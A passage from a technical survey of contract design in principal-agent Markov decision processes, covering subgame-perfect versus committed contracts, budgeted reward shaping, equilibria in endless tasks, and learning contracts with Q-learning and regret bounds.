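where r is her reward for the same result. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen had proved the one-step version in 2021, and Bollini and colleagues extend it to whole tasks. The formula is the same as p′ = p + √ε · (r − p), so the agent now receives his old pay plus a fraction √ε of the profit the principal would have made under the old policy.

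Giving the agent a √ε share of the principal's old profit limits the damage he can do by disobeying. Disobeying can raise his old payoff by at most ε, so he will do it only if his share of her old profit falls by no more than ε. That profit can therefore fall by at most ε/√ε = √ε. His share costs her at most another H√ε, because her reward in each of the model's H steps is at most 1. Her total loss is at most (H + 1)√ε.

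In the final state above, √ε is about 0.089, and the payment for L rises from 0.99 to about 1.04. The agent works, and the principal gets about 0.46. She loses 0.046 compared with her plan, well below the bound of 0.18.

In a longer task, the agent may respond to the new payments with actions other than the recommended ones. The algorithm therefore replaces the recommendations with his actual best responses and recalculates the promises so that they are honest again. The guarantee then holds however he breaks ties, whereas the exact optimum requires him to follow the recommendation whenever he is indifferent.

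The method runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee requires a very fine grid. Suppose a task has 20 steps, no payment exceeds 1, and the principal will accept a loss of 1 out of a possible 20. She needs ε = (1/21)², or about 0.0023, which makes δ about 0.0000014. The grid then has roughly 14 million promises for every state and time step, each with its own optimisation problem. A much coarser grid might work well in practice, but this theorem would not guarantee the result.

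### Older results in economics

Economists used both memory and promised utility long before anyone asked how fast a computer could find the contract. Rogerson (1985), in *Repeated Moral Hazard*, showed that when a risk-averse agent repeats a task, an outcome that affects his pay today also affects his pay in later periods, because spreading a reward over time is cheaper. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that a principal in an endless relationship can summarise the history by the utility she has promised the agent.

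In the running example, memory helps because of limited liability. The principal has to leave the agent some rent to make him work later, and she can use the prospect of that rent to reward earlier work too. Rogerson's reason for memory does not apply here, since a risk-neutral agent does not care when he is paid.

Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-Term Contracts and Long-Term Agency Relationships*, asked when a series of short-term contracts can achieve everything a long-term one can. They required that both sides have equal access to credit, that contracts can use all public information, and that both sides know each other's preferences and the technology whenever they make a new contract. They also required that, at every date, giving one party more means giving the other less.

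That last condition fails in the row for the final states, where both players' payoffs rise together as the promise rises from 0 to 0.1. The principal cannot get effort for less than 0.1 of rent, so she harms herself too if she treats the agent badly. A threat to do so is therefore believable only if she has bound herself in advance. In Plambeck and Zenios's model the agent earns no rent, so the principal has no such threat, and memoryless contracts are enough.

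### A commitment problem and a recursion that does not solve it

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their statement of the problem, the principal chooses a contract policy x at the start to maximise her value, given that the agent then picks his best response to the whole of x. This is a commitment problem over memoryless policies. They claim in their first theorem that the backward recursion solves it in polynomial time.

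In the running example, the recursion gives the SPE value of 1, but the optimal solution to the stated commitment problem has value 1.056. If the recursion solved the commitment problem, it would also solve the problem that Bollini and colleagues proved NP-hard, since the two papers consider the same class of policies.

One step of the argument is wrong. Wu and colleagues correctly start by fixing a complete plan of action for the agent and working backwards to find the cheapest contracts that induce it. This works because a lower rent in a later state never forces the principal to leave the agent more in an earlier one, since she can always make up the difference with direct pay. She could then repeat the calculation for every plan and choose the best. In the running example, which has only eight plans, effort everywhere earns her 1, effort everywhere except in s_R earns her 1.056, and no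 other plan earns more than 0.66.

Since the number of plans grows exponentially, Wu and colleagues combine the two stages and choose the best action in each state as they work backward. Their proof by induction shows that each contract is optimal given the later contracts, but not that an optimal policy for the whole task must use later contracts that are optimal from their own states onward. An optimal policy must do so in an ordinary MDP, but not here, because the contract in s_R changes what the agent does in s₀.

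Wu and colleagues remark in an appendix that letting the principal commit at the beginning loses no generality, because she can predict the agent's responses and plan her later moves accordingly. This is right if she commits to the contracts she would have offered anyway, but she may prefer to commit to different ones. The latest listed revision of the paper, dated 2 July 2024, still contains both the commitment problem and the claim that the recursion solves it.

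The recursion still correctly finds the SPE, and the theorem needs only a different statement of the problem. But the difference affects their results on learning, which measure regret, the principal's total shortfall from the best policy over many episodes. One of their two methods optimises the entire contract policy at once, while the other uses the recursion, so they optimise for different values. In the running example, a principal who used the recursion's contracts from the first episode would fall short of the commitment value by 0.056 in every episode. Her regret against that value would grow in proportion to the number of episodes rather than to its square root, the rate given in the theorem.

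## Observed actions and tasks without a fixed end

The agent earns rent, and the principal wants to make threats, because she cannot see his actions. If she can see each action and pay for it directly, she gets the same payoff under SPE as under commitment. This holds even when the task has no last step, a case in which hidden actions cause new difficulties.

### Paying for the action itself

In the observed-action version of the model, a contract lists a payment for each action instead of each outcome. Let V₀(s) be what the agent would expect from state s onward if nobody ever paid him, and let Q₀(s, a) be what he would expect if he took action a first. To induce a, the principal pays

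b(s, a) = V₀(s) − Q₀(s, a)

for that action and nothing for any other. This is exactly what he gives up by not taking his favourite action. He is then indifferent, and by the usual convention he does what she wants. His expected total is still V₀(s), as if there were no principal.

In the running example, the agent's favourite action is idling and V₀ is zero everywhere. The principal pays 0.8 for effort in every state, just enough to cover the agent's cost.

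| | Principal's total | Agent's total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden actions, SPE | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hidden actions, commitment | 1.056 | 0.1 | 1.156 |
| Observed actions | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

A principal who cannot commit would therefore pay up to 0.2 to monitor the agent, while one who can commit would pay up to 0.144.

The payment can differ from the cost of effort if the agent himself prefers one state to another. Suppose he gets 0.3 from being in s_L, whatever he does there. Effort in s₀ raises his chance of reaching s_L by 0.8, which is worth 0.24 to him, so the principal needs to pay only 0.56. His expected payoff under this contract is 0.03, the same as if he were unpaid and idled.

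### Why one round is enough

With hidden actions, the alternating procedure needs up to T+1 rounds because each change in the later contracts changes the agent's rent, and so changes what the principal must pay for effort in earlier states. With observed actions, the agent earns no rent. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the procedure starts from a policy that never pays, it finds an SPE in one round, whether or not the task has a last step. The agent first computes Q₀, and the principal then makes the payments above wherever they are worth making. These payments leave the agent's values unchanged, so his responses are still correct and a second round would change nothing.

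The starting policy can affect how many rounds the procedure needs. Suppose it starts from a policy that pays 1 for effort in s_L and nothing elsewhere. The agent then values s_L at 0.2 and would work in s₀ for 0.64. In the first round the principal offers 0.64 in s₀ but also cuts the payment in s_L to 0.8. The agent would now refuse the offer in s₀, because he no longer gains anything from reaching s_L. The principal needs a second round to correct the offer.

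The principal gains nothing from commitment. Payments are never negative, so under any policy the agent can behave as if he were unpaid and get at least V₀(s₀). The principal therefore cannot keep more than the largest possible surplus minus V₀(s₀). The contracts above reach this limit, because they leave the agent exactly V₀(s₀) and the principal then gains from every increase in the surplus. The limit also applies to binding policies that use the whole history. Ivanov and colleagues also conclude that commitment brings no gain, by checking the ways the principal might pay less in one state by changing her offers in later ones.

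The principal's problem is thus an ordinary MDP in which she does the work herself. Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky, in *Optimal Incentive Strategy in a Discounted Stochastic Stackelberg Game*, prove this for an endless task in which a manager pays producers according to their output and the state of the market. The manager's best payoff is what she would get if she ran production herself and bore the producers' costs. Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky assume that producing nothing costs nothing, so V₀ is zero.

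The manager refunds the production cost and adds a small bonus for the level she wants, so there is no need to assume that ties go her way. With one producer and a discount factor of β, a bonus of ε(1 − β) per step adds up to ε over the endless task after discounting, and ε can be as small as she likes.

### A limited budget

Because V₀ never changes, the principal can decide separately in each state how much to pay for each action. A fixed budget makes these decisions depend on each other, since money set aside for one state is no longer available for another.

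Research on this problem began as policy teaching, in which an interested party adds limited incentives to an MDP to change the agent's behaviour. If she knows which policy she wants him to follow, a linear program finds the incentives (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009). Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied the harder case in which she must also choose the policy. They proved that it is NP-hard and solved it with mixed-integer programming, which can be very slow on large problems.

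Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, look for special cases that an efficient method can solve approximately. Their principal announces a non-negative bonus for each state-action pair. The bonuses must total at most B, and she maximises her own reward without subtracting what she pays. One example is a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for trying less familiar roads.

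Every announced bonus counts once toward the budget, however likely the agent is to collect it. To induce effort in all three states of the running example, the principal needs a budget of 2.4, although she will pay out only 1.6. With a budget of 1.6, she can induce effort in two states. Her best choice is s₀ and s_L, for an expected reward of about 2.68, compared with 2.8 for all three states. Choosing s_L and s_R would yield only 1.56. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that their methods also work with a limit on the money actually paid.

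Even very simple tasks of this kind are NP-hard. In the paper's example, the agent moves at random to one of N states. In state i he can take a free action that earns nothing, or an action that costs him cᵢ and earns the principal vᵢ. The principal has to decide which costs to cover. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Suppose she has a budget of 10, one action costs 6 and earns 7, and two others cost 5 and earn 5 each. The first has the best ratio of value to cost, but paying for it leaves too little for either of the others, so she does better to pay for those two.

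### Two kinds of task that can be approximated

The first class consists of stochastic trees, in which only one state leads to any given state. The branch the task takes may still depend on chance. The running example is a stochastic tree.

Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm for trees, STAR, divides the budget into units of size ε and works backwards from the final states. For each state and each possible budget, it calculates the most the principal can earn from there on by choosing which action to induce, at the price V₀(s) − Q₀(s, a), and how to divide the rest of the budget among the branches that may follow. The algorithm does not have to recalculate the price for each division, because bonuses further along the tree leave the agent's value unchanged.

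Rounding each bonus up to a whole unit wastes up to ε per state. With STAR, the principal therefore earns at least as much as with the best solution for budget B, but may need a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states. To keep the overspend to 1% in a tree with 100 states, the principal would divide B into 10,000 units. The running time is polynomial, but it grows with the cube of the number of units, so it can still be long.

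In the second class, each action leads with certainty to one next state, but several routes may lead to the same state. STAR fails here because it could assign the same state a different budget for each route into it. However, the principal can afford a plan if and only if the agent's loss from following it instead of his favourite plan is at most B.

Another of the paper's examples has two steps and four possible routes:

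| First and second move | Agent's own reward | Principal's reward | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, left | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Right, left | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Right, right | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the principal induces the second route and gets 3.5. She can discard the third, because the second costs her the same and earns more. DFAR, the algorithm for this class, works backwards and, in every state, keeps only the pairs of rewards that no other pair beats. If all rewards are multiples of ε, at most about 2H/ε pairs remain in each state, where H is the number of steps, and the result is exact. Otherwise, DFAR rounds the rewards, and its solution may need a budget of B + Hε and earn up to Hε less than the best solution for B.

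Both classes have a limited number of steps. Neither result covers tasks that combine chance with several routes to the same state, as MDPs usually do.

### An endless task with hidden actions

With hidden actions, the T+1 proof must start from a last step. Ivanov and colleagues use an endless two-state task with a discount factor of 0.9 to show what can happen without one.

In both s₁ and s₂, effort changes the state with probability 0.9 and idling changes it with probability 0.1. Effort costs the agent 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. The principal gets 1.5 whenever the state changes, and she can base payment only on whether it changed.

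The procedure starts from a policy that never pays, and then repeats itself:

| Round | Pay that the agent expects later | Payment he needs to work in s₁ | Payment he needs to work in s₂ | Principal's new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.25 | 2.50 | Offer 1.25 in s₁ |
| 2 | 1.25 for every change from s₁ | 1.65 | 2.10 | Offer nothing |
| 3 | None | 1.25 | 2.50 | Offer 1.25 in s₁ |

In round 1, paying for effort in s₁ brings the principal 0.9 · (1.5 − 1.25) = 0.225 in the current step, while idling brings her 0.15. She therefore plans to offer 1.25 on every visit and expects a total of about 1.64 from s₁ onward. But repeated offers give the agent a reason to stay in s₁, so he idles, and keeping to the plan would bring her only about 0.65. In round 2 he asks for 1.65, which is more than the change is worth to her, so she stops paying and her total is 1.5. Once he expects no pay,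 he will again work for a smaller payment, and the cycle restarts.

These figures use the reward of 1.5 that Ivanov and colleagues give for both states. Their printed Q-values for the principal instead match a reward of 2 for leaving s₂. The cycle occurs with either reward.

If the principal could see the agent's effort, she would pay 1 for it in s₁ and nothing in s₂. He would still expect zero, so these prices would never change. The procedure would stop after one round, and the principal would expect 1.88 from s₁ onward.

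### Whether there is anything to find

A procedure can cycle because it keeps missing an equilibrium or because there is none. A direct calculation can settle this for policies that depend only on the current state, known as stationary policies. If the principal does not randomise, she has four options: to induce effort in neither state, in one of them, or in both. For each, one can calculate the payments that the agent would require if he expected her to keep to the policy for ever. The last column gives what she would then gain by changing her offer once:

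| Where she induces effort | Payment the agent requires | Profitable change | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | Offer 1.25 in s₁ | 0.075 |
| Only in s₁ | 1.84 | Offer nothing in s₁ | 0.13 |
| Only in s₂ | 3.68 | Offer nothing in s₂ | 0.59 |
| In both | 0.125 in s₁ and 3.625 in s₂ | Offer nothing in s₂ | 0.74 |

She can profit by deviating in every case, so none of the four policies is part of an equilibrium. The procedure considers only policies of this kind, so a better way of updating them would not help.

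An equilibrium exists if the principal randomises. On each visit to s₁, she has a 7/36 chance (about 0.19) of offering 4/3 for a change of state, and otherwise offers nothing. She never pays in s₂. The agent sees the actual offer before he acts, and works if he is offered at least 4/3.

Two conditions determine these numbers. For the principal to be willing to randomise, paying and not paying must be equally good. Without paid effort she expects 1.5 from either state, so she doesn't mind which one comes next and only has to compare the current step:

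0.9 · (1.5 − b) = 0.15, which gives b = 4/3

The agent's price in s₁ is 1.25 + 0.9 · [U(s₁) − U(s₂)], so he requires exactly 4/3 when he values s₁ above s₂ by 5/54, or about 0.093. This difference comes entirely from the chance that the principal makes an offer in s₁, and a probability of 7/36 produces it. She would rather not pay if more frequent offers raised his price above 4/3, and she would want to pay every time if less frequent offers lowered it.

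The agent expects about 0.18 from s₁ and 0.08 from s₂. The principal gets 1.5, no more than if she never paid. If the reward for leaving s₂ is 2, a similar equilibrium exists in which she offers about 1.48 with probability about 0.48.

The alternating procedure cannot stay in this equilibrium even if it starts there. Both offers are best responses to the agent, and any rule that makes the principal always choose the same one restarts the cycle.

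### Ending the task very late

Giving the task a last step in the distant future makes backward induction possible again, but in this example the solution does not converge as the task gets longer. The principal pays for effort in s₁ in the last step, pays nothing in the three steps before it, and pays again in the fifth-last step. This pattern repeats every four steps, however long the task is.

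This happens because the agent wants to be in s₁ when an offer is due. Shortly before then, effort in s₁ is expensive to induce because it would probably move him to another state. The effect shrinks by 28% with each step further back from the offer, and four steps before it, effort is cheap enough for the principal to pay for it.

If this pattern repeats forever, with an offer of about 1.31 in s₁ at every fourth step, it is also an equilibrium of the endless task, and neither player randomises. The endless task therefore lacks only an equilibrium that is both stationary and deterministic. If a principal solved a long finite version and then used her first-step contract forever, her policy would depend on the length she chose and would not be an equilibrium.

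### Equilibria in endless games generally

Once players can randomise, every game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a stationary equilibrium. Fink proved this in 1964, as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) recounts. The theorem applies directly to a principal-agent MDP if payments have an upper limit and come in whole cents, because the agent then moves at only finitely many pairs of a state and an offer.

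With a continuum of payments, a similar argument seems to work. Given any guess at the two players' future values, the principal has one least-payment contract to consider for each action. Each contract's value to each player changes continuously with the guess. If the principal may randomise between contracts that are equally good for her, the map from guesses to new values satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Some guess is therefore among the new values it can produce, and it gives a stationary equilibrium. The argument does not provide a fast way to find one.

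The general answer is less favourable for a leader who commits at the start. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, study endless games in which the leader commits to a stationary policy, possibly a random one, and the follower plays his best response. "Strong" means that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. They require a single policy to be the leader's best choice from every starting state.

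Such a policy always exists in an MDP, but Bucarey and colleagues give examples of games in which it does not. The running example shows how this can happen, although it has only two steps. A principal who starts in s₀ wants to bind herself to pay nothing in s_R, while one who starts in s_R wants to pay 1 for L there, so no single list of contracts is best for both.

They also define a fixed-point equilibrium, in which the leader's policy is best in each state given the values both players expect from the next state onward. This is close to SPE in the contract problem. Their examples show that a fixed-point equilibrium may not exist either, that both solutions may exist and differ, and that value iteration, which repeatedly applies a Bellman-type equation, may fail to converge even when a fixed point exists.

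If the follower is myopic, meaning that his best response depends only on his current reward, both solutions exist and coincide, and value iteration converges. Bucarey and colleagues also study games in which the players' interests are opposed or identical, and games that never return to an earlier state. Unlike an agent who earns rent, an agent with observed actions and no interest in which state comes next behaves like a myopic follower, since he needs only his current cost refunded.

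Their examples do not carry over automatically to contracts. In their games the follower knows the leader's policy but not the move she has just drawn from it, whereas the agent sees the actual contract before he acts. A random offer can therefore affect the agent only through what he expects to happen later.

An earlier paper by Vorobeychik and Singh, *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, claims in its abstract that stationary policies are enough in such games. Bucarey and colleagues credit it with an existence result only for players who have the same rewards, and their counterexamples rule out a general existence result for equilibrium as they define it. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that stationary equilibria exist when one player's gain is the other's loss, which excludes a principal and an agent who both profit from good work. *Self-consistent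 Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria for Infinite Horizon Stochastic Games* has an existence result for opposed or partly shared interests, but in continuous time and under conditions that exclude some exceptional games.

### A principal who commits for ever

The principal can avoid much of the difficulty if she can commit to contracts that depend on the whole history. In the two-state task, she can offer about 1.20 for a change from s₁ on every visit, and announce that she will never pay again once the agent has failed to leave s₁ after an offer. The agent then gains nothing by staying in s₁, and leaving keeps the later offers open, so he works for less than 1.25. The principal expects about 1.70 from s₁ onward, compared with 1.5 in the stationary equilibrium. She needs the commitment because, after a failure, she would like to make another offer.

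Renner and Schmedders (2020), in *Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models*, prove that the infinite-horizon problem of a committed principal has a unique value function and that value iteration converges to it. In their basic model, the same one-step problem repeats forever. The agent may be risk-averse and may choose from a continuum of effort levels. There are finitely many outcomes, and payments lie between zero and a fixed maximum. They otherwise assume little more than continuity, and they use the agent's promised utility to track the history.

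The proof uses a contraction, a property that the alternating procedure lacks. The committed principal chooses a current contract and a promise for each outcome. The promises she can make depend on what the agent can be given, not on what she will later want to give him. Therefore, if her estimate of her future value is wrong by at most δ, her estimate of today's value is wrong by at most βδ, where β is the discount factor.

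The result concerns the principal's value, which several contracts may achieve. Each round of the calculation is still demanding because the computer has to solve a one-step contract problem for every promise, and with a continuum of effort levels this is no longer a linear program. Renner and Schmedders avoid the calculus shortcut that Mirrlees showed to be invalid. If the agent's expected utility is a ratio of polynomials in his effort, they can replace his choice of effort with ordinary equations and inequalities, and a standard solver can handle the resulting problem. They approximate other utility functions by polynomials.

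One application is unemployment insurance, where the government cannot see how hard someone looks for work. The best policy lowers benefits over time. It relies on the threat of a very bad distant state, in which the person gets no benefits and would lose all later earnings to the insurance premium. A calculation that left out promises the government hardly ever has to keep would miss this threat. If people can leave the scheme when it becomes worse than having no insurance, the threat is no longer available, and benefits may stay constant for a time.

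Renner and Schmedders assume that the agent cannot secretly save or borrow. If the agent could hide savings, the principal would no longer know how much a given payment matters to the agent, and a single promise would not summarise the history. When they published the paper, they knew of no reliable method for solving problems without a fixed end that combine such hidden states with a continuum of choices.

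## Learning the contracts when the task's dynamics are unknown

The calculations so far all require known costs and probabilities. A principal who doesn't know them can still use the alternating procedure, with a program that learns to solve each player's MDP by trial and error.

### Q-learning for both players

Q-learning is a standard method for this. The program keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The program doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because over time the next states appear in the observed steps in proportion to their probabilities. In large tasks, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

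Ivanov and colleagues train two such networks. The agent's network estimates his truncated Q-function, which leaves out the current payment. Let a′ be the action the principal would currently choose to induce in the next state s′, and b′ the contract that induces it. The target is:

r(s, a) + γ · [expected payment under b′ + Q̄(s′, a′)]

The principal's network estimates the contractual Q-function. If b\* is the least-payment contract for action a in state s, and o is the outcome that occurred, the target is:

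rᵖ(s, o) − b\*(o) + γ · q(s′, a′)

Each update computes the contracts by solving the linear programs with the agent's latest estimates. In the running example, if the estimates for the final states are already correct, the agent's target for effort in s₀ is −0.8 + 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.7. The principal's target is 1.056 after outcome L and 0.5 after R, which averages to 1. The agent's target and the principal's average target both match the exact solution.

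Ivanov and colleagues update the two networks together instead of fully solving one player's problem before starting on the other's. This speeds up training, but the proof that T+1 rounds are enough does not cover this method.

### What the principal must know about the agent

The linear programs require the agent's truncated Q-values, which are private information, but the principal has access to them during training. The training program picks an action to recommend, carries it out, and records the agent's cost and the outcome. No separate agent can refuse the action, so the principal in effect trains on a simulated copy of the agent.

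The principal also needs to know the outcome probabilities. Ivanov and colleagues assume that she does, but they also tried estimating them with a third network and found no difference. That was an easy test, because the probabilities were the same in every state. They suggest ways to avoid needing the agent's Q-values, such as choosing from a grid of contracts, but did not test them.

A real agent who had to report his costs to the principal would have a reason to exaggerate them. If he claims that effort in a final state costs him 0.9 instead of 0.8, the principal pays 1.125 for L, his rent rises from 0.1 to about 0.21, and her payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.39.

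After training, Ivanov and colleagues test the contracts on a different agent, who calculates his exact best response to them. This shows whether the contracts still work when the agent does not share the errors in the estimates.

### The error bound and nudging

The jump in the principal's payoff can turn a small error in the estimates into a large loss. Proposition 4.1 of Ivanov and colleagues aims to limit this loss. Let δₜ be the largest new error in the principal's estimates at step t, and εₜ the largest in the agent's. Errors at later steps carry over to earlier ones, so the totals are:

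Dₜ = δₜ + γ · δₜ₊₁ + γ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Eₜ = εₜ + γ · εₜ₊₁ + γ² · εₜ₊₂ + …

According to the proposition, the principal can secure at least:

equilibrium value − 2 · D₀ − (2 / d_min) · Σₜ γᵗ · Eₜ

To do so, she pays slightly more than her estimates require, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging. Each incentive constraint now requires the recommended action to beat every other action by a margin of 2 · Eₜ, because the constraint compares two estimates and each may be wrong by up to Eₜ.

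The number d_min measures how well outcomes distinguish actions. Each action has an outcome that is the best evidence of it, and that outcome is more likely under this action than under any other. The smallest such difference in probability in the whole task is d_min, which is 0.8 in the running example.

Suppose each player's estimates there have new errors of up to 0.01 per step. The margin in a final state is then 0.02, which raises the payment for L from 1 to 1.025 and costs the principal about 0.02 on average. The bound on her loss over the whole task is 0.04 + 0.075 = 0.115. Without nudging, offering slightly too little in s₀ could cost her more than 0.4.

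The bound requires every action to have an outcome that is more likely under it than under any other action. Having at least as many outcomes as actions does not guarantee this, although Ivanov and colleagues claim it does. Suppose the running example also had a third outcome that never occurs and a third action, half effort, that gives L with probability 0.5. No outcome would then be more likely under half effort than under both of the other actions.

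More seriously, errors in the principal's estimates of her own values can lower her total by more than the bound allows. In the near-tie from the discussion of equilibrium, L is worth 9/8 in s₀, 1.13 in s_L and 1.12 in s_R. In equilibrium, the principal pays for effort in s_L but not in s_R, and her total is 0.319. If she knows the agent's values exactly but her estimates of her own values in the final states are wrong by up to 0.003, she may instead pay for effort in s_R but not in s_L.

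This mistake reduces her payoff by only about 0.004 in either final state, but it makes the agent prefer s_R, so effort in s₀ becomes too expensive and her total falls to 0.221. She loses almost 0.1, although the bound on her loss is at most 0.012 even if she makes errors of the same size in s₀. Nudging would not help, because she has not misjudged the agent. The proof takes this part of the bound from planning with a single decision maker, where a mistake in a later state cannot change another player's earlier behaviour.

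### The game-tree experiment

In 2024, Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on random binary trees with 1,023 states each, representing ten-stage projects. In every state, the agent chooses between a free action and a costly one, and each produces its own outcome with probability 0.9. The costs and the principal's rewards are random and average 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. In equilibrium, the principal pays for the costly action in about 60% of states.

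They generated three trees and trained the networks five times on each, without nudging. Each run took 160,000 steps, or about 16,000 passes through the tree. They then compared the results with the exact equilibrium:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Principal's payoff against an agent who responds exactly | Within 1–2% of the equilibrium value |
| States in which she recommends the equilibrium action | About 90% |
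| Agent's payoff | Above or below the equilibrium value by a similar absolute amount |

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that most of the wrong recommendations are in states that the agent rarely reaches or where the choice hardly matters. The shape of the tree supports this, since half of the states are in the last stage and training visits each of these about 31 times on average.

The small loss is still surprising, since a least-payment contract fails if its payments are even slightly too low. Ivanov and colleagues report how often the principal recommended the right action, but not how often the exact agent took it. The two agents in a small version of the Coin Game did need nudging.

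The trees are also a favourable test, because the outcomes reveal a lot about the actions, the principal knows their probabilities, and the tasks are small enough to solve exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the networks can come close to a known answer, but not how well they would do on a task too large to check.

### Searching for the agent's price

A principal who learns as she goes makes mistakes, and her regret is the total shortfall they cause over T episodes. If regret grows in proportion to √T or T^(2/3), her average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the average loss is a task-dependent constant times 0.001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

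Wu and colleagues limit regret by first searching for the payments at which the agent changes his action. Suppose that in a final state of the running example, the principal knows only that the required payment for L is between 0 and 1.5. She offers 0.75 and he idles, so she offers 1.125 and he works. She keeps offering the midpoint of the remaining range, and after seven offers she knows the required payment to within about 0.012. The search works because she sees his action after she has paid him; she could not be sure of it from the outcome alone.

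She then adds a safety margin ε to the incentive constraints, much like nudging, and starts to balance exploration against use of what she knows. For each action, she estimates the reward minus the payment and adds a bonus that is larger for actions she has seen less often. She induces the action with the highest total. Its bonus shrinks as she gathers data, so if the action disappoints, she moves on to another.

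For one-step tasks, Wu and colleagues show that the regret after the search is at most of order:

η · √T + T · ε / λ

Here η is the largest payment allowed. The number λ plays a similar role to d_min, but the evidence for an action may be a set of outcomes rather than a single one. If a search of about √T episodes can reduce the margin needed to 1/√T, total regret is also of order √T.

The rates depend on what the principal knows and what she may pay for:

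| Task | Basis for pay | Agent's costs | Other main assumptions | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | His action | Unknown | None on the outcomes | √T |
| One step | The outcome | Unknown | λ is positive, and she starts with a contract that induces each action | T^(2/3) |
| One step | The outcome | Known | λ is positive | √T |
| Several steps | The next state | Known | A similar condition on outcomes, and conditions on how often the task can reach each state | √T |

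The orders leave out logarithmic factors and constants. In every row, the principal sees the action after paying, and the agent already knows his costs and the probabilities.

The rate in the second row is slower because she has to study actions that she does not want. To find the cheapest contract for effort, she has to know what idling would produce under the same contract. She therefore induces every action for about T^(2/3) episodes, which leaves an error of about T^(−1/3) in her estimates. That error reduces her total payoff over the remaining episodes by about T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3).

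Known costs reduce the need for this. At a contract x that leaves the agent indifferent between actions a and a′, the following equation holds:

Σₒ [P(o | a) − P(o | a′)] · x(o) = c(a) − c(a′)

If the principal knows the right-hand side of the equation, she can work out the differences in probability from several such contracts. If she doesn't, doubling both sides gives an equation that fits just as well, so she can't determine the actual sizes of the differences, which Wu and colleagues' procedure needs.

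In a task with several steps, the principal varies one step's contract at a time and keeps later contracts fixed, so that the agent's continuation values do not change during the search. She also offers high pay for moving to the state she wants to study.

Wu and colleagues give two ways to choose the contracts after this search. One optimises the whole policy at once, which uses the data well but has no efficient algorithm. The other uses the backward recursion, which is fast but multiplies part of the regret bound by (1/λₛ)^(H−1), where H is the number of steps and λₛ is a constant from their assumptions. With 20 steps and λₛ = 0.5, this factor is more than 500,000. The stated rate for the recursion also holds only when regret is measured against the SPE value.

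### Learning from outcomes alone

The assumption that the principal sees the action afterwards is strong for a model of hidden effort. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, drop it for one-step tasks with two actions. The agent's cost per unit of effort is unknown. If it never changes, the best achievable regret is of order √T. The principal searches much as above, but has to judge from noisy outcomes whether the agent worked. She then settles on a contract with some protection against error. If an opponent may choose a new cost in every round, the best achievable regret is of order T^(2/3).

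Learning is much harder in richer problems, such as when a principal repeatedly meets an agent whose type is drawn at random from an unknown distribution. For this setting, Dütting and colleagues report that with m outcomes and no restriction on the contract except a cap on payments, regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, that is about 316,000, close to the regret of a principal who learns nothing.

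If the principal restricts herself to linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the reward, the rate improves to T^(2/3). Her payoff then depends only on that share and, despite some jumps, changes with it in a fairly orderly way. The rate is measured only against the best linear contract, which may be worse than the best contract overall. In the running example the two are equally good, because R is worth nothing to her and paying 1 for L is the same as giving the agent 9/14 of the reward, about 64%.

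*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) uses this simplification in an experiment where agents solve mathematics problems with language models of different sizes. The principal tries 21 shares over 3,000 episodes, and with both pairs of models she ends up close to the share that theory predicts. The agent is already trained and does not change, so the experiment does not test whether she could learn while he was adapting to her.

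With a grid of this kind, the principal also doesn't have to approach the jump in small steps. If the shares in the running example were 5 percentage points apart, she would find that 60% fails and 65% works, and she would keep 0.49 instead of 0.5.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) does learn in small steps. It learns linear contracts in multi-step tasks by policy gradients, which gradually adjust each player's policy to raise that player's payoff. This would fail against an exact agent in the running example, for the reason given earlier. It may work better while the agents are also learning, since a learning agent's probability of working typically rises gradually with pay.

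### An agent who misleads the learner

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent gives his best response in each episode as if he would never return. They have large internet platforms in mind, where one driver or content creator has almost no influence on what the platform learns. The assumption is much less plausible for a factory owner who hires the same contractor every week.

Suppose the agent in the running example returns for every episode and decides to refuse any payment below 1.3 for L. The principal's search then ends near 1.3 instead of 1. The agent loses about 0.72 in total by refusing four offers he would otherwise have accepted, but he then earns 0.27 more per episode and recovers the loss within three episodes. A single agent who returned in every round and looked ahead could manipulate the searches of Poiani and Bernasconi in the same way.

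Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, design a method for an agent who looks ahead. In each round he has new private information, such as his current cost, and the principal asks him to report it. She never sees his action or finds out whether his report is true, but he knows her whole algorithm. She protects herself by delaying her use of what she learns. If the agent values the future less than the present, a lie that benefits him only much later is not worth what he loses by it now.

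For example, suppose refusing one offer lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 now and would raise it by 0.27 in every later episode. If his discount factor is 0.9 from one episode to the next, a delay of 32 episodes is enough to make the refusal unprofitable. If he did not discount the future, no delay would be long enough.

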